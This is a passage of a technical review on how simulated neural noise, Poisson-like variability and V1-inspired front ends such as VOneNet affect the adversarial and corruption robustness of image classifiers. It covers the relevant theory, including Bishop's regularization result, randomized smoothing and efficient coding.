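# Neural noise as a source of brain-like robustness in artificial networks

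## Noisy neurons, fragile networks and the claim that connects them

Neural noise is the part of a neuron's response that changes from one presentation of the same stimulus to the next. Artificial neural networks, the layered programs that recognise images and speech, ordinarily have none, so the same picture always produces the same numbers in every layer. A change to the picture too small for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one if someone has computed the change for that purpose. Several research groups have added simulated neural noise to vision and hearing networks and found that the networks became more resistant to such changes. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether the noise makes the networks process images and sounds more as brains do.

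### Why the same image produces different spikes

Neurons in the visual cortex signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that experimenters count over a fixed window after an image appears. Suppose a neuron fires 7, 3, 4, 1 and 5 spikes when the same image is shown five times. The mean count is 4, and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is also 4. The Fano factor is the variance divided by the mean, so here it is 1. Real neurons can be even less reliable. *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination* reports recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to process images. On average, the neurons fired on fewer than 20% of trials, even when the stimulus had the highest contrast and longest duration in the experiment.

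A Fano factor of 1 is characteristic of a Poisson process. *Is there signal in the noise?* (Ecker and Tolias, 2014) describes a neuron of this kind as one that either spikes or does not at any moment, with a probability that does not depend on its earlier spikes. The variance of the spike count then equals the mean. This "Poisson-like" noise grows with the response. A neuron that averages 4 spikes has a standard deviation of 2, and one that averages 100 has a standard deviation of 10, so the more active neuron varies more in absolute terms but less relative to its mean. Modellers imitate this noise by adding a random number to each unit of a network, with a variance equal to the unit's activity.

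The Poisson rule is an approximation. Ecker and Tolias found variances close to the mean in awake monkeys that were only holding their gaze still. Rupasinghe, Charles and Pillow (2026), in *Continuous partitioning of neuronal variability*, report that the variance commonly exceeds the mean elsewhere. In their model of macaque visual areas, the Fano factor approaches 1 when the counting window is short or the firing rate is low. Nurminen, Bijanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits*, recorded from V1 in anaesthetised macaques and found that the Fano factor also changed with the size of the pattern on the screen, and that this change differed between layers of the cortex.

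Some of the variability comes from the light itself, since photons reach the eye at random times. More arises at synapses, the junctions between neurons, where an incoming spike often fails to release any transmitter. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the usual probability of release between 0.2 and 0.8. The neuron's firing threshold then magnifies small disturbances. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* (Carandini, 2004) found that the voltage inside neurons of cat V1 varied by only a few thousandths of a volt between trials. But many stimuli bring the average voltage only just to the threshold, where a small fluctuation determines whether the neuron stays silent or fires a burst of spikes. Arousal and attention add slower drifts in excitability that many neurons share, which is one reason the noise of two neurons tends to rise and fall together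 (noise correlation). Some of these drifts are presumably signals about something other than the image, but they still count as neural noise because the term covers anything that changes between presentations, whatever the cause.

### How a network learns, and how an attacker fools it

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, and returns a probability for each possible label. The layers between input and output consist of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer below and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. In a convolutional network, the usual design in this field, each type of unit applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so it responds to the same pattern wherever that pattern appears.

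Training consists of choosing the weights. For each labelled image *x* with correct label *y*, a loss function ℓ measures how badly the network did, and is large when the correct label received a low probability. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch of images. Writing θ for all the weights together, the goal is

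θ* = arg min over θ of E[ ℓ(x, y; θ) ],

where E is the average over the training images. The percentage of correct answers on new, unaltered images is the network's clean accuracy.

This recipe does not specify which properties of the image the network should use. Any property that predicts the label will lower the loss, including faint patterns that people never notice. A robust feature is a property that still predicts the right answer after small perturbations. A human-shared feature is one that people also use for recognition. The two kinds overlap, but a robust feature need not be human-shared. If every photograph of a horse in the training set carried a large watermark, the watermark would be a robust feature, but no person would use it to recognise a horse.

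*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an image that is close to an original by some measure of distance but receives the wrong label. The difference between the two images is the adversarial perturbation. Three measures of its size are common, all using colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store 256 levels per colour, so one grey level is a step of 1/255 on this scale.

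The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the straight-line distance. The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Shifting every value by one grey level gives an L-infinity size of 1/255, an L2 size of about 1.5 and an L1 size of about 590. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 on all three measures. An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 1/255 must therefore make small changes across the image, while one with an L1 limit of 40 could change just forty values from 0 to 1.

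The standard way to find such perturbations is projected gradient descent (PGD). It is a white-box attack, which means that the attacker knows the whole network, weights included. The attacker begins with the original image, or with a random point very near it, and computes the loss for the correct label. Backpropagation then gives the gradient once more, but with respect to the pixels, while the weights stay fixed. Each pixel value takes a small step in whichever direction raises the loss. If the accumulated change δ to any value now exceeds the limit ε, the attacker cuts it back to ε; this is the "projection". Then the cycle starts again from the altered image. For an L-infinity limit, one cycle is

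δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ℓ), −ε, +ε ),

where α is the step size and ∇ℓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. (The attacker also keeps every value between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image.) Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations of gradient descent in their attacks. A noisy network complicates matters, because its gradient differs from run to run, and a noise-averaging attack deals with this by averaging the gradient over many noise samples before each step.

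Adversarial attacks can severely reduce a network's accuracy. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) tested ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's accuracy fell from 75.6% on clean images to 16.4% under a panel of PGD attacks, with L-infinity limits from a quarter of a grey level to one grey level and matching L2 and L1 limits.

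The best-established remedy is adversarial training: run the attack during training, and teach the network the correct label for the attacked image. The goal becomes

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ],

with δ inside the size limit. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is the ordinary work of training. An adversarially trained ResNet50 reached 52.3% on the same panel of attacks. It paid for this with a clean accuracy of only 62.4%, and the training takes far more computation.

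The adversarially trained network also did worse than the plain one on common corruptions, which are ordinary kinds of image damage not designed to fool a network. The usual test set, ImageNet-C, has fifteen of them in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), each at five levels of severity. The adversarially trained network got 32.3% of these images right, compared with 38.8% for the plain one. Greater robustness to adversarial perturbations therefore doesn't imply greater robustness to snow or blur, so a claim that a network is "robust" should specify the kind of disturbance.

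### Comparing a network with recorded neurons

To test whether a network resembles V1, experimenters show the same images to an animal and to the network, then measure how well the activity of the network's units predicts the activity of each neuron. Dapello and colleagues used recordings of 102 neurons in macaque V1 and 450 images of textures and visual noise. For each neuron, they fitted a regression on nine-tenths of the images to predict the neuron's responses from a weighted combination of unit activities, then tested it on the remaining tenth. They repeated this ten times so that each image was left out once. The network's V1 predictivity is the share of the variance that the regression predicts on the left-out images.

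One layer of a network can have hundreds of thousands of units, so an ordinary regression that used them all as predictors, with only a few hundred images, could fit almost any set of responses. Dapello and colleagues therefore used partial least squares, which first condenses the units into a few combinations that vary most closely with the neural responses.

Neural noise limits what any such comparison can achieve, since a model that receives only the image cannot predict fluctuations unrelated to it. Experimenters estimate this limit by showing the same images repeatedly and measuring how much of the variation in a neuron's spike count depends on the image. In the recordings for *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, monkeys saw tens of thousands of photographs, most of them once, but saw the 75 in the test set many times.

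V1 predictivity measures how units respond to images but not how those responses fluctuate, so a network without any noise can score well on it.

### Three claims

Interest in brain-like robustness owes much to Dapello and colleagues' finding that, among 30 networks, those with higher V1 predictivity also kept more of their accuracy under weak white-box attacks (r = 0.85). A year earlier, for *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li and colleagues (2019) had recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and trained a network to represent images in a similar way. This network classified images with random noise or adversarial perturbations more accurately than a baseline network. Both groups took the fragility of ordinary networks as a sign that such networks rely on features that people do not use.

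Neither finding is about neural noise. The adversarially trained networks in the correlation had higher V1 predictivity than any of the others, and their units were not noisy. Dapello and colleagues introduced noise in the next network they built, VOneNet. Its front end, or first stage, is a fixed simulation of V1 with Poisson-like noise, and its back end is an ordinary trained classifier. Since then, discussions of noise and robustness have tended to conflate three claims.

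To test the claim that noise makes networks robust, an experimenter has to compare networks with and without the noise, using an attack strong enough to make the result credible. The claim that noise makes networks more like brains requires the same comparison, but against recordings from animals. Success on one test does not imply success on the other. For example, VOneNets with and without noise had nearly the same V1 predictivity but very different robustness.

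The most ambitious claim is the causal one, that noise does both things by pushing networks to learn features that people also use. A network could pass the other two tests and still fail this one if it had learned robust features that people don't use, like the watermark on the horses. Evidence for the causal claim must therefore be about the features themselves, such as whether people and noisy networks make the same mistakes.

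### Four explanations

If a noisy network does keep more of its accuracy under attack, Dapello and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the effect of noise on training. When the units of the front end fluctuate, the later layers cannot depend on any difference between images that is smaller than the fluctuations. A feature that separates cats from dogs only slightly stops lowering the loss, and the weights shift to features that separate them widely. On this account, training with noise selects better features, so the benefit should remain when the noise is removed. Some of it did, since VOneNet kept more than half of its gain with the noise switched off during the attack. This result supports the claim that noise selects robust features, but it doesn't show that humans use the same features.

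Those who regard noise as a generic smoother start from the fact that nothing in the argument so far requires a brain. A network trained with noise learns to give a good answer on average over a small neighbourhood of each image, and that average changes more slowly than the underlying function. On this view, only the amount of noise matters, so plain random noise in any layer of any classifier should work about as well as noise that resembles the cortex's. Engineers had already used noise as a defence before VOneNet. When Dapello and colleagues added their own noise to an ordinary ResNet50, after its first block of layers, robustness rose considerably, though by less than half as much as with the full V1 front end. The result suggests that smoothing contributes to the effect, but it does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because the noise was still Poisson-like and scaled to the activity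 of V1 neurons.

Alternatively, the noise may only hide the network's weaknesses from the attacker. Athalye and colleagues call this problem "stochastic gradients". An attack that samples the randomness only once per step gets a poor estimate of the true gradient, so it can miss perturbations that would fool the network, even though they are as small and as plentiful as before. This was a known concern well before VOneNet. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to unusable gradients, whether from randomness or other causes. Better attacks broke six of the seven completely. If this fully explains the gain in robustness, the gain should disappear once the attacker averages over enough noise.

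Finally, the gain may come mostly from the features to which the noise is added. V1 neurons respond to edges and stripes of particular orientations and widths, so a front end with such filters passes on different information than an ordinary network's first layer does. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) states this position in its title. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the approach to the stages of vision before the cortex and reports better performance on common corruptions. VOneNet also offers evidence for this explanation, because its V1 features more than doubled what the noise contributed to robustness. The case is strongest for common corruptions, on which VOneNet did slightly better without its noise, and weakest for adversarial perturbations, where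 removing the noise did more harm than any other change that Dapello and colleagues made to the front end.

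## What theory says noise does to a learner

The idea that noise smooths a learner is twenty-five years older than VOneNet. Engineers had noticed that networks trained on slightly noisy inputs often did better on new data, and Bishop showed mathematically why in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). His argument requires only calculus and applies to any flexible learner.

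### Small noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Take a network with a single output f(x), whose correct value is y, and train it to minimise the squared error (f(x) − y)². Each time the network receives an example, the training program adds a fresh random number ξᵢ to every input xᵢ. These numbers are independent of one another, with mean zero and standard deviation s. If s is small, a Taylor expansion gives the output on the noisy input:

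f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ fᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢ ξⱼ fᵢⱼ,

where fᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to input i, and fᵢⱼ is a second derivative. Now subtract y, square the result and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero. A product ξᵢξⱼ also averages to zero, unless i and j are the same input, in which case it averages to s². To order s², this leaves

E[ (f(x + ξ) − y)² ] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + s² Σᵢ fᵢ² + s² (f(x) − y) Σᵢ fᵢᵢ.

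The last term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop showed that it hardly matters at the end of training. The best output for a given input is the average of the correct values for that input, give or take a correction of order s². So f(x) − y averages out to something of order s², which makes the whole term of order s⁴. For the purposes of training, then,

error with noise ≈ error without noise + s² ‖∇f(x)‖².

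The penalty is the noise variance times the squared gradient, so a network trained with noise loses some accuracy on the training data, but its output changes less when the input changes. Adding the penalty directly to the loss and training without noise would give the same weights. This is one reason to expect some of the benefit to remain when the noise is turned off, as it did in VOneNet.

A small adversarial perturbation of L2 size ε changes the output most when it points along the gradient, by about ε‖∇f‖. Random noise rarely points that way. In an image with 150,528 colour values, noise of standard deviation s has an L2 size of about 388s (√150,528 ≈ 388), yet it typically changes the output only as much as a perturbation of size s along the gradient. A network can therefore tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a much smaller adversarial perturbation. The penalty reduces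 sensitivity to both by shrinking the gradient.

Training with small noise penalizes a network's sensitivity unevenly. For a classifier with two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, Bishop's result gives a penalty of ½s² p(1 − p)‖∇a‖², where s is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that the network gives to one class, and a is the score from which it computes p. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Small noise therefore does little to reduce the network's sensitivity around images it classifies with confidence, although an attacker will want to change those too. For larger noise, the Taylor expansion behind this result fails, and other arguments are needed.

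The same derivation works for noise added to the units of an inner layer. Under Poisson-like noise, the variance of unit i equals its activity aᵢ, so aᵢ replaces s² and the penalty becomes

Σᵢ aᵢ (∂f/∂aᵢ)².

For equal sensitivity, a unit with a mean activity of 100 contributes 25 times as much to the penalty as a unit with a mean of 4, so the later layers perform best when they rely less on small changes in very active units. The approximation is least accurate for quiet units, whose noise is large relative to their activity.

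Noise in the input neurons shrinks the best weights in a small model from *When Response Variability Increases Neural Network Robustness to Synaptic Noise* (Basalyga and Salinas, 2006). One stimulus drives two input neurons at rates of 1 and 0.8, and another drives them at 0.8 and 1. A single output neuron has to give 1 for the first stimulus and 0 for the second. Without noise, the paper's formula gives best weights of 2.78 and −2.22, which together magnify the small difference between the stimuli. If each rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of 32% of its mean, the best weights shrink to 0.75 and −0.23. The average outputs are then 0.57 and 0.38 instead of 1 and 0, so the network loses much of its ability to separate the stimuli.

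In this model the noise variance grows with the square of the rate, faster than under the Poisson rule. Basalyga and Salinas got qualitatively the same results with additive noise and with Gaussian, uniform and exponential distributions, and concluded that the variance mattered most. They studied damage to the network's connections, not perturbations of the input, and in one case suitable response noise cancelled about a fifth of the squared error. Still, the result fits the view of noise as a generic smoother better than the view that its biological details are important.

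### How far a perturbation can change a noisy response

Bishop's penalty influences which weights the network learns. Noise that stays on after training has a further effect that doesn't depend on the weights of the later layers.

Suppose that a perturbation shifts the average activity of a layer by a distance d (the L2 size of the shift), and that every unit in the layer has independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. The later layers receive one noisy sample, either from the cloud of responses to the original image or from the same cloud moved by d. The best possible test of which cloud the sample came from is to check on which side of the midpoint it lies. A sample lies on the original image's side with probability Φ(d/2s) if the image is unaltered and 1 − Φ(d/2s) if it is altered, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The difference between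 the two is

2Φ(d/2s) − 1.

No other test can do better. Whatever the later layers compute, the answer "cat" corresponds to some set of noisy responses, so the probability of that answer cannot change by more than this amount either. This is a case of the data processing inequality, the principle that processing a signal cannot add information to it. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved the corresponding result for noise on the input image and showed that an attack can therefore lower a noisy classifier's accuracy by at most the same bound.

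| Shift relative to noise (d/s) | Largest possible change in any output probability |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 percentage points |
| 1 | 38 percentage points |
| 2 | 68 percentage points |
| 4 | 95 percentage points |

If no permitted perturbation shifts the layer's response by more than 0.2s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise, a network with 70% clean accuracy keeps at least 62% under any attack. This limit depends on the information in the noisy response, so an attacker with better gradients cannot get around it. Noise can therefore make a network more robust, rather than only making successful attacks harder to find. Whether it does so in a given network depends on d/s, where d is the largest shift an attack can cause, and researchers have to measure this ratio.

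The ratio d/s can be large for several reasons. One is that small changes add up over units. If a perturbation changes each of 150,528 units by just 0.01, the total shift d is 3.9, and with s = 1 the bound is already about 95 points. The layers before the noise may also magnify the perturbation. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) handles this by limiting the sensitivity of those layers, meaning the largest change in their output per unit of change in the image. The argument also requires that no connection carry the image around the noisy layer to a later one.

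Under Poisson-like noise, an attacker would do well to activate silent units, because each unit's shift counts relative to that unit's own standard deviation, and quiet units have hardly any noise. If a perturbation raises the expected spike count of an active neuron from 10 to 10.1, the best test for the change gains little more than one percentage point. If it raises a silent neuron's expected count from 0 to 0.1, the gain is almost ten points, because a single spike proves that something has changed.

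Averaging n independent noisy responses to the same image divides the noise by √n, which also weakens the bound. With 100 repetitions, a d/s of 0.2 becomes 2, and the bound rises from 8 to 68 points.

### Voting over many noisy passes

Repetition nevertheless underlies the best-known guarantee in this field. In randomized smoothing, a program adds Gaussian noise to every colour value of the image, runs an ordinary classifier on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The answer is the label that comes up most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation of L2 size below

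R = (s/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

changes the winner. For example, let s be 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, and let the classifier answer "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" on 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the certified radius R is 0.32. An attacker with this budget could change a single colour value by 82 grey levels. Spread over a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same budget comes to a fifth of a grey level per value.

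In the proof, the worst classifier that would still give these percentages has a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog", at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the image by 0.32 towards this boundary lowers the share of "cat" answers from 90% to exactly 50%, and any other classifier that gives the same percentages does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing else about the classifier, so the result applies to any network, whether or not it resembles the visual cortex.

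On ImageNet, a ResNet50 with s = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, meaning that 49% of its answers were correct and guaranteed not to change under perturbations up to that size. Its ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3, s = 1 gave the highest certified accuracy, 12%, with an ordinary accuracy of 44%. Cohen and colleagues trained the underlying classifiers on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images can't be expected to recognise noisy ones.

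This guarantee doesn't carry over to a network with a noisy V1 model at the front. The theorem concerns the winner of the vote, while a single pass gives one draw from the distribution. At the edge of the certified radius in the example, a single pass could be wrong half the time even though the winner had not yet changed. A single pass also cannot estimate p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to do so, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph. The theorem also assumes equal Gaussian noise on all pixel values. A V1 model adds its noise after filtering the image, in amounts that depend on the filters' responses, so a certificate would need a new proof that accounts for how far a pixel change can move those responses. The Gaussian assumption may be less of an obstacle, because *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019)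 proves robustness results for noise from the exponential family, a wide class of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

Whether a vote helps depends on the image. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the right answer on 55% of noisy copies, and a worst-case perturbation with d/s = 0.2 lowers this to 47%. A single pass loses only eight points of accuracy, but a vote over enough copies goes from almost always right to almost always wrong. For the image with 90% "cat" answers, the same perturbation leaves at least 86%, and the vote stays right.

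A majority vote over noisy copies of an input works best when there are few possible answers. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcriptions, so voting on whole sentences was barely better than a single pass. They voted word by word instead. At their higher noise level, the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2 got 63% of words wrong, compared with 9.7% without noise. Training on noisy speech cut this to 16%, and adding a vote over 16 passes cut it to 12%. Most of the improvement came from training, so a network can learn to tolerate noise that would otherwise make it far less accurate.

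### Strong cues and faint cues

A classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using two numbers illustrates what such adaptation may involve. The strong cue is +2 or −2, and its sign is right 90% of the time. The faint cue is +0.1 or −0.1, and its sign is always right.

Without noise, the best strategy is to rely on the faint cue. A classifier that multiplies the faint cue by 21 and adds the strong cue is always correct, because the faint cue then contributes 2.1, which outweighs the strong cue's 2 even when the strong cue is wrong. But an attacker who can change each cue by 0.2 can reverse the faint cue, which drops this classifier's accuracy from 100% to zero. A classifier that uses only the strong cue stays at 90% under the same attack.

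If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to each number, the sign of the faint cue is right with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%. The sign of the strong cue is right with probability 0.9 × Φ(2) + 0.1 × Φ(−2), or 88%. The classifier that was perfect without noise is now right only 57% of the time, because it multiplies the noise on the faint cue by 21 along with the cue itself. Training with this noise will shift the weight to the strong cue, which makes the classifier resistant to attack. This is a simple example of Dapello and colleagues' feature-selection account.

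Real images contain such faint cues. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that maps an image x to a number, and writes the image's label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image.

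Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to show that non-robust features carry real information. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, where guessing would give 10%.

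In principle, traces of robust features could have contributed to that figure. A second version gave each class one fixed wrong label (all dogs became cats, say), so any robust feature the network learned would lead to wrong answers on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered photographs.

Later work has disputed the scope of this explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural image features are, and proposes to test whether a network can learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. If many successful attacks exploit bugs, selecting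 better features would not stop them, but making the network's output smoother might.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case with two classes whose images form Gaussian clouds. The best classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance. A faint feature with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a weight of 1,000. A strong feature with an average of 2 and enough variation to be right 90% of the time gets 0.8. Adding noise of variance 1 changes the weights to about 0.1 and 0.6, so the strong feature now has the larger weight. Adversarial training has a similar effect in their model, because the network learns as though the faint feature were more variable than it is.

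The two-cue example leaves out repetition, however. If 400 units carry the faint cue, each with its own independent noise, a later layer can add them up. The signal grows 400-fold and the noise only 20-fold, so the faint cue becomes as distinct as a cue of size 2 and is right 98% of the time. A faint texture spread over a whole photograph could survive the noise this way, and an L-infinity attacker who can make small changes everywhere could still reverse it. Noise correlations matter because the later layer could not average away noise that the units share.

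### Strong features and human-shared features

The theory so far does not imply that people use the strong cue. The cue is strong because it is large compared with the noise, measured in the units of the layer where the noise enters. For noise on pixels, the measure is L2 size. Brightening a whole photograph by ten grey levels has an L2 size of about 15, yet it barely changes what anyone sees in it. Turning a patch of five by five pixels from black to white is obvious on a plain background, though its L2 size is only 8.7.

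Features that people use can therefore be weak by the network's measure, like the thin stroke that turns an O into a Q, while strong features can be ones that people ignore, like the watermark on the horse photographs or the overall colour of the background. Ilyas and colleagues similarly interpret adversarial training as imposing a preference on the features a network learns. They argue that making networks both robust and interpretable will require building human priors explicitly into training.

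For noisy networks, some of that prior could come from the front end. If experimenters add the noise after a set of V1-like filters, a feature is strong when it strongly changes the filters' responses, which may be closer to what counts as a large change for a person. In that case, much of the selection of human-shared features comes from the filters, and the noise only sets how strong a feature must be for the network to learn it. The claim that noise makes networks learn the features people use therefore depends on an extra assumption about the layer where the noise is added.

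### Amplifying a cue above the noise

A learner that can change the layers before the noise can escape these constraints, even though the network stays noisy, by amplifying the faint cue first. With a gain of 20, a cue of size 0.1 becomes a cue of size 2, and unit noise added afterwards does it little harm. The attacker's perturbation grows by the same factor, so d/s rises from 0.2 to 4 and the bound on the change in output rises from 8 points to 95.

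Lecuyer and colleagues placed a noise layer inside their networks and warned that training, if left unchecked, would increase the sensitivity of the layers before it and void the robustness guarantee. They held that sensitivity fixed by either normalising the weights or correcting them after every training step. VOneNet avoids the problem because the weights of its V1 model do not change during training.

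How easily a network can escape noise by raising its gain depends on the kind of noise. If the noise is constant, a gain of g multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by g. If the noise is Poisson-like, its standard deviation grows by √g, so the ratio also grows by only √g. For example, suppose a unit with Poisson-like noise has an average activity of 1, and a cue moves it up or down by 0.1. Making the cue twice as large as the noise takes a gain of 400, which also raises the average activity to 400. If the standard deviation grows in proportion to the activity, as in the model of Basalyga and Salinas, raising the gain does not improve the ratio.

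The network could also avoid most Poisson-like noise without raising its activity. It could subtract 0.9 from the unit before the noise enters, so that the unit's activity is either 0 or 0.2. The cue is as large as before, but the noise is much smaller because the unit is nearly silent. Poisson-like noise therefore constrains the network only if something limits both its total activity and its freedom to rearrange that activity. In an artificial network, fixed weights or a penalty on activity could do this. In a brain, spikes use energy and neurons can fire only so fast.

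### Efficient coding with noisy neurons

The theory of efficient coding holds that early vision uses roughly the filters that would transmit the most information about natural images through limited and noisy neurons. Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, found that the best filters depend heavily on noise. Without noise, their theory reduces to an older proposal by the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, that early vision removes redundancy from the image, but noise makes the best strategy very different. The filters they derived for one pathway of the retina agreed with measured ones at all signal-to-noise levels.

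How the retina should encode an image depends on how noisy the image is, as an example with two neighbouring pixels shows. Their brightness is usually similar in natural images, so suppose each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If we divide both their sum and their difference by √2 to put them on the same scale, the sum has a variance of 1.9 and the difference a variance of 0.1. To remove the redundancy, the retina should amplify the difference about 4.4 times as much as the sum, so that both use the neurons' range equally. This is roughly what a centre-surround filter does when it responds to the contrast between a spot and its surroundings. But if each pixel also has noise with a variance of 1, as it might in dim light, the difference is almost all noise. Amplifying it would waste the neurons' capacity, so it is better to add the pixels together. Atick and Redlich (1992),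 in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, used this trade-off to predict how human sensitivity to contrast changes with the level of light, and compared the predictions with measurements.

In this example, noise determines how much to amplify the difference between neighbouring pixels, but the difference is worth treating separately because the pixels are correlated. If they were independent, their sum and difference would have the same variance and there would be no redundancy to remove. Linsker, who proposed that each layer of a perceptual network should preserve as much information as possible, also obtained centre-surround cells from simple models in which nearby inputs were correlated.

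Noise can even change the type of filter a model learns. Doi and Lewicki, in *A Theory of Retinal Population Coding*, note that efficient-coding models typically predict filters for edges of a particular orientation, which match neurons in V1 but not in the retina. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011) trained a population of model neurons on natural images, with noise in both the input and the neurons and a penalty for each spike. The neurons learned centre-surround filters like the retina's. Without the noise, the best filters were localised and oriented, as in V1.

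This complicates the simplest version of the claim that noise makes networks brain-like. Noise does shape the features in these models, but it favours the retina's features over those of V1. The models are also optimised to preserve information about the whole image, whereas a classifier can discard anything that doesn't help with the label. Efficient coding therefore supports the general idea that noise and limited activity together shape what a system represents, but it doesn't predict which features a noisy classifier will learn.

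### Noise in the world

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a broader argument about noise and shared features as part of his natural abstraction hypothesis. He considers noise in the world. The details of one part of the world influence distant parts only through many intermediate steps, and each step adds noise, so most details are lost along the way. The information that survives is carried by many parts at once or conserved by the steps. For instance, someone across the room from a container of gas can learn its temperature but not the positions of its molecules. Wentworth expects different learners, human or artificial, to arrive at similar concepts because only this surviving information is available to them.

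Similarly, the repeated faint cue survives the noise because 400 units carry it. But noise in the world removes the same details for every observer, while neural noise affects only the learner that has it, and the details it removes depend on that learner's filters and gains. Wentworth's argument could be right even if neural noise did nothing to make networks more human. The world's noise also doesn't remove everything that people overlook. The features that Ilyas and colleagues isolated are ones people overlook, yet they were still present in the photographs and predicted the label.

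## Networks with a simulated noisy visual cortex in front

Dapello and colleagues built VOneNet in 2020 to test whether a simulated V1 would make ordinary image classifiers more robust, an idea they got from the correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness. They based most of its front end, the VOneBlock, on published measurements of neurons in primate V1. The block has three stages (a set of filters, a simple nonlinearity and a source of noise), and training changes only the rest of the network.

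### From a photograph to noisy responses

The filters are Gabor filters, which are small patches of light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges. A Gabor filter responds strongly where the image has stripes or an edge of the same orientation and width. At position (x, y) from the centre, its weight is

g(x, y) = (1 / 2πσ₁σ₂) · exp( −u²/2σ₁² − v²/2σ₂² ) · cos(2πfu + φ),

where u is the distance across the stripes and v the distance along them. The cosine produces the stripes, with frequency f and phase φ (the position of the light and dark bars). The exponential fades them out over a distance σ₁ in one direction and σ₂ in the other. Rotating the axes u and v sets the orientation.

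Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' orientations, frequencies and sizes at random from distributions measured in primate V1, instead of learning the filters through training, as is usual. Only the phase was not based on such measurements, and they made every value equally likely. They assumed that each image spans 8 degrees of the visual field, a little less than a fist at arm's length, so one degree covers 28 of the 224 pixels. They excluded stripes that repeat more than 5.6 times per degree, or once every 5 pixels, because the images are too coarse for them. Each filter covers 25 by 25 pixels in one colour channel, compared with 7 by 7 pixels in the first layer of ResNet50. The 512 filters are each applied at 56 by 56 positions, giving about 1.6 million units.

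Half of the filters belong to simple cells, which pass on positive outputs and set negative ones to zero. The other half belong to complex cells, whose response does not depend on exactly where the light and dark bars fall. For complex cells, the model applies each filter twice, the second time with the stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and combines the two outputs a and b as √((a² + b²)/2). If stripes in the image slide sideways, a and b change like the cosine and sine of an angle, so the combined response stays the same.

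Then comes the noise. Its effect depends on how many spikes a response stands for, so Dapello and colleagues rescaled the responses to match spike counts in a window of 25 milliseconds. V1 neurons in their reference data fired 0.324 spikes on average in such a window during a stimulus, and 0.073 spikes without one. The model adds an independent random number to each rescaled response:

R′ = R + √R · z,

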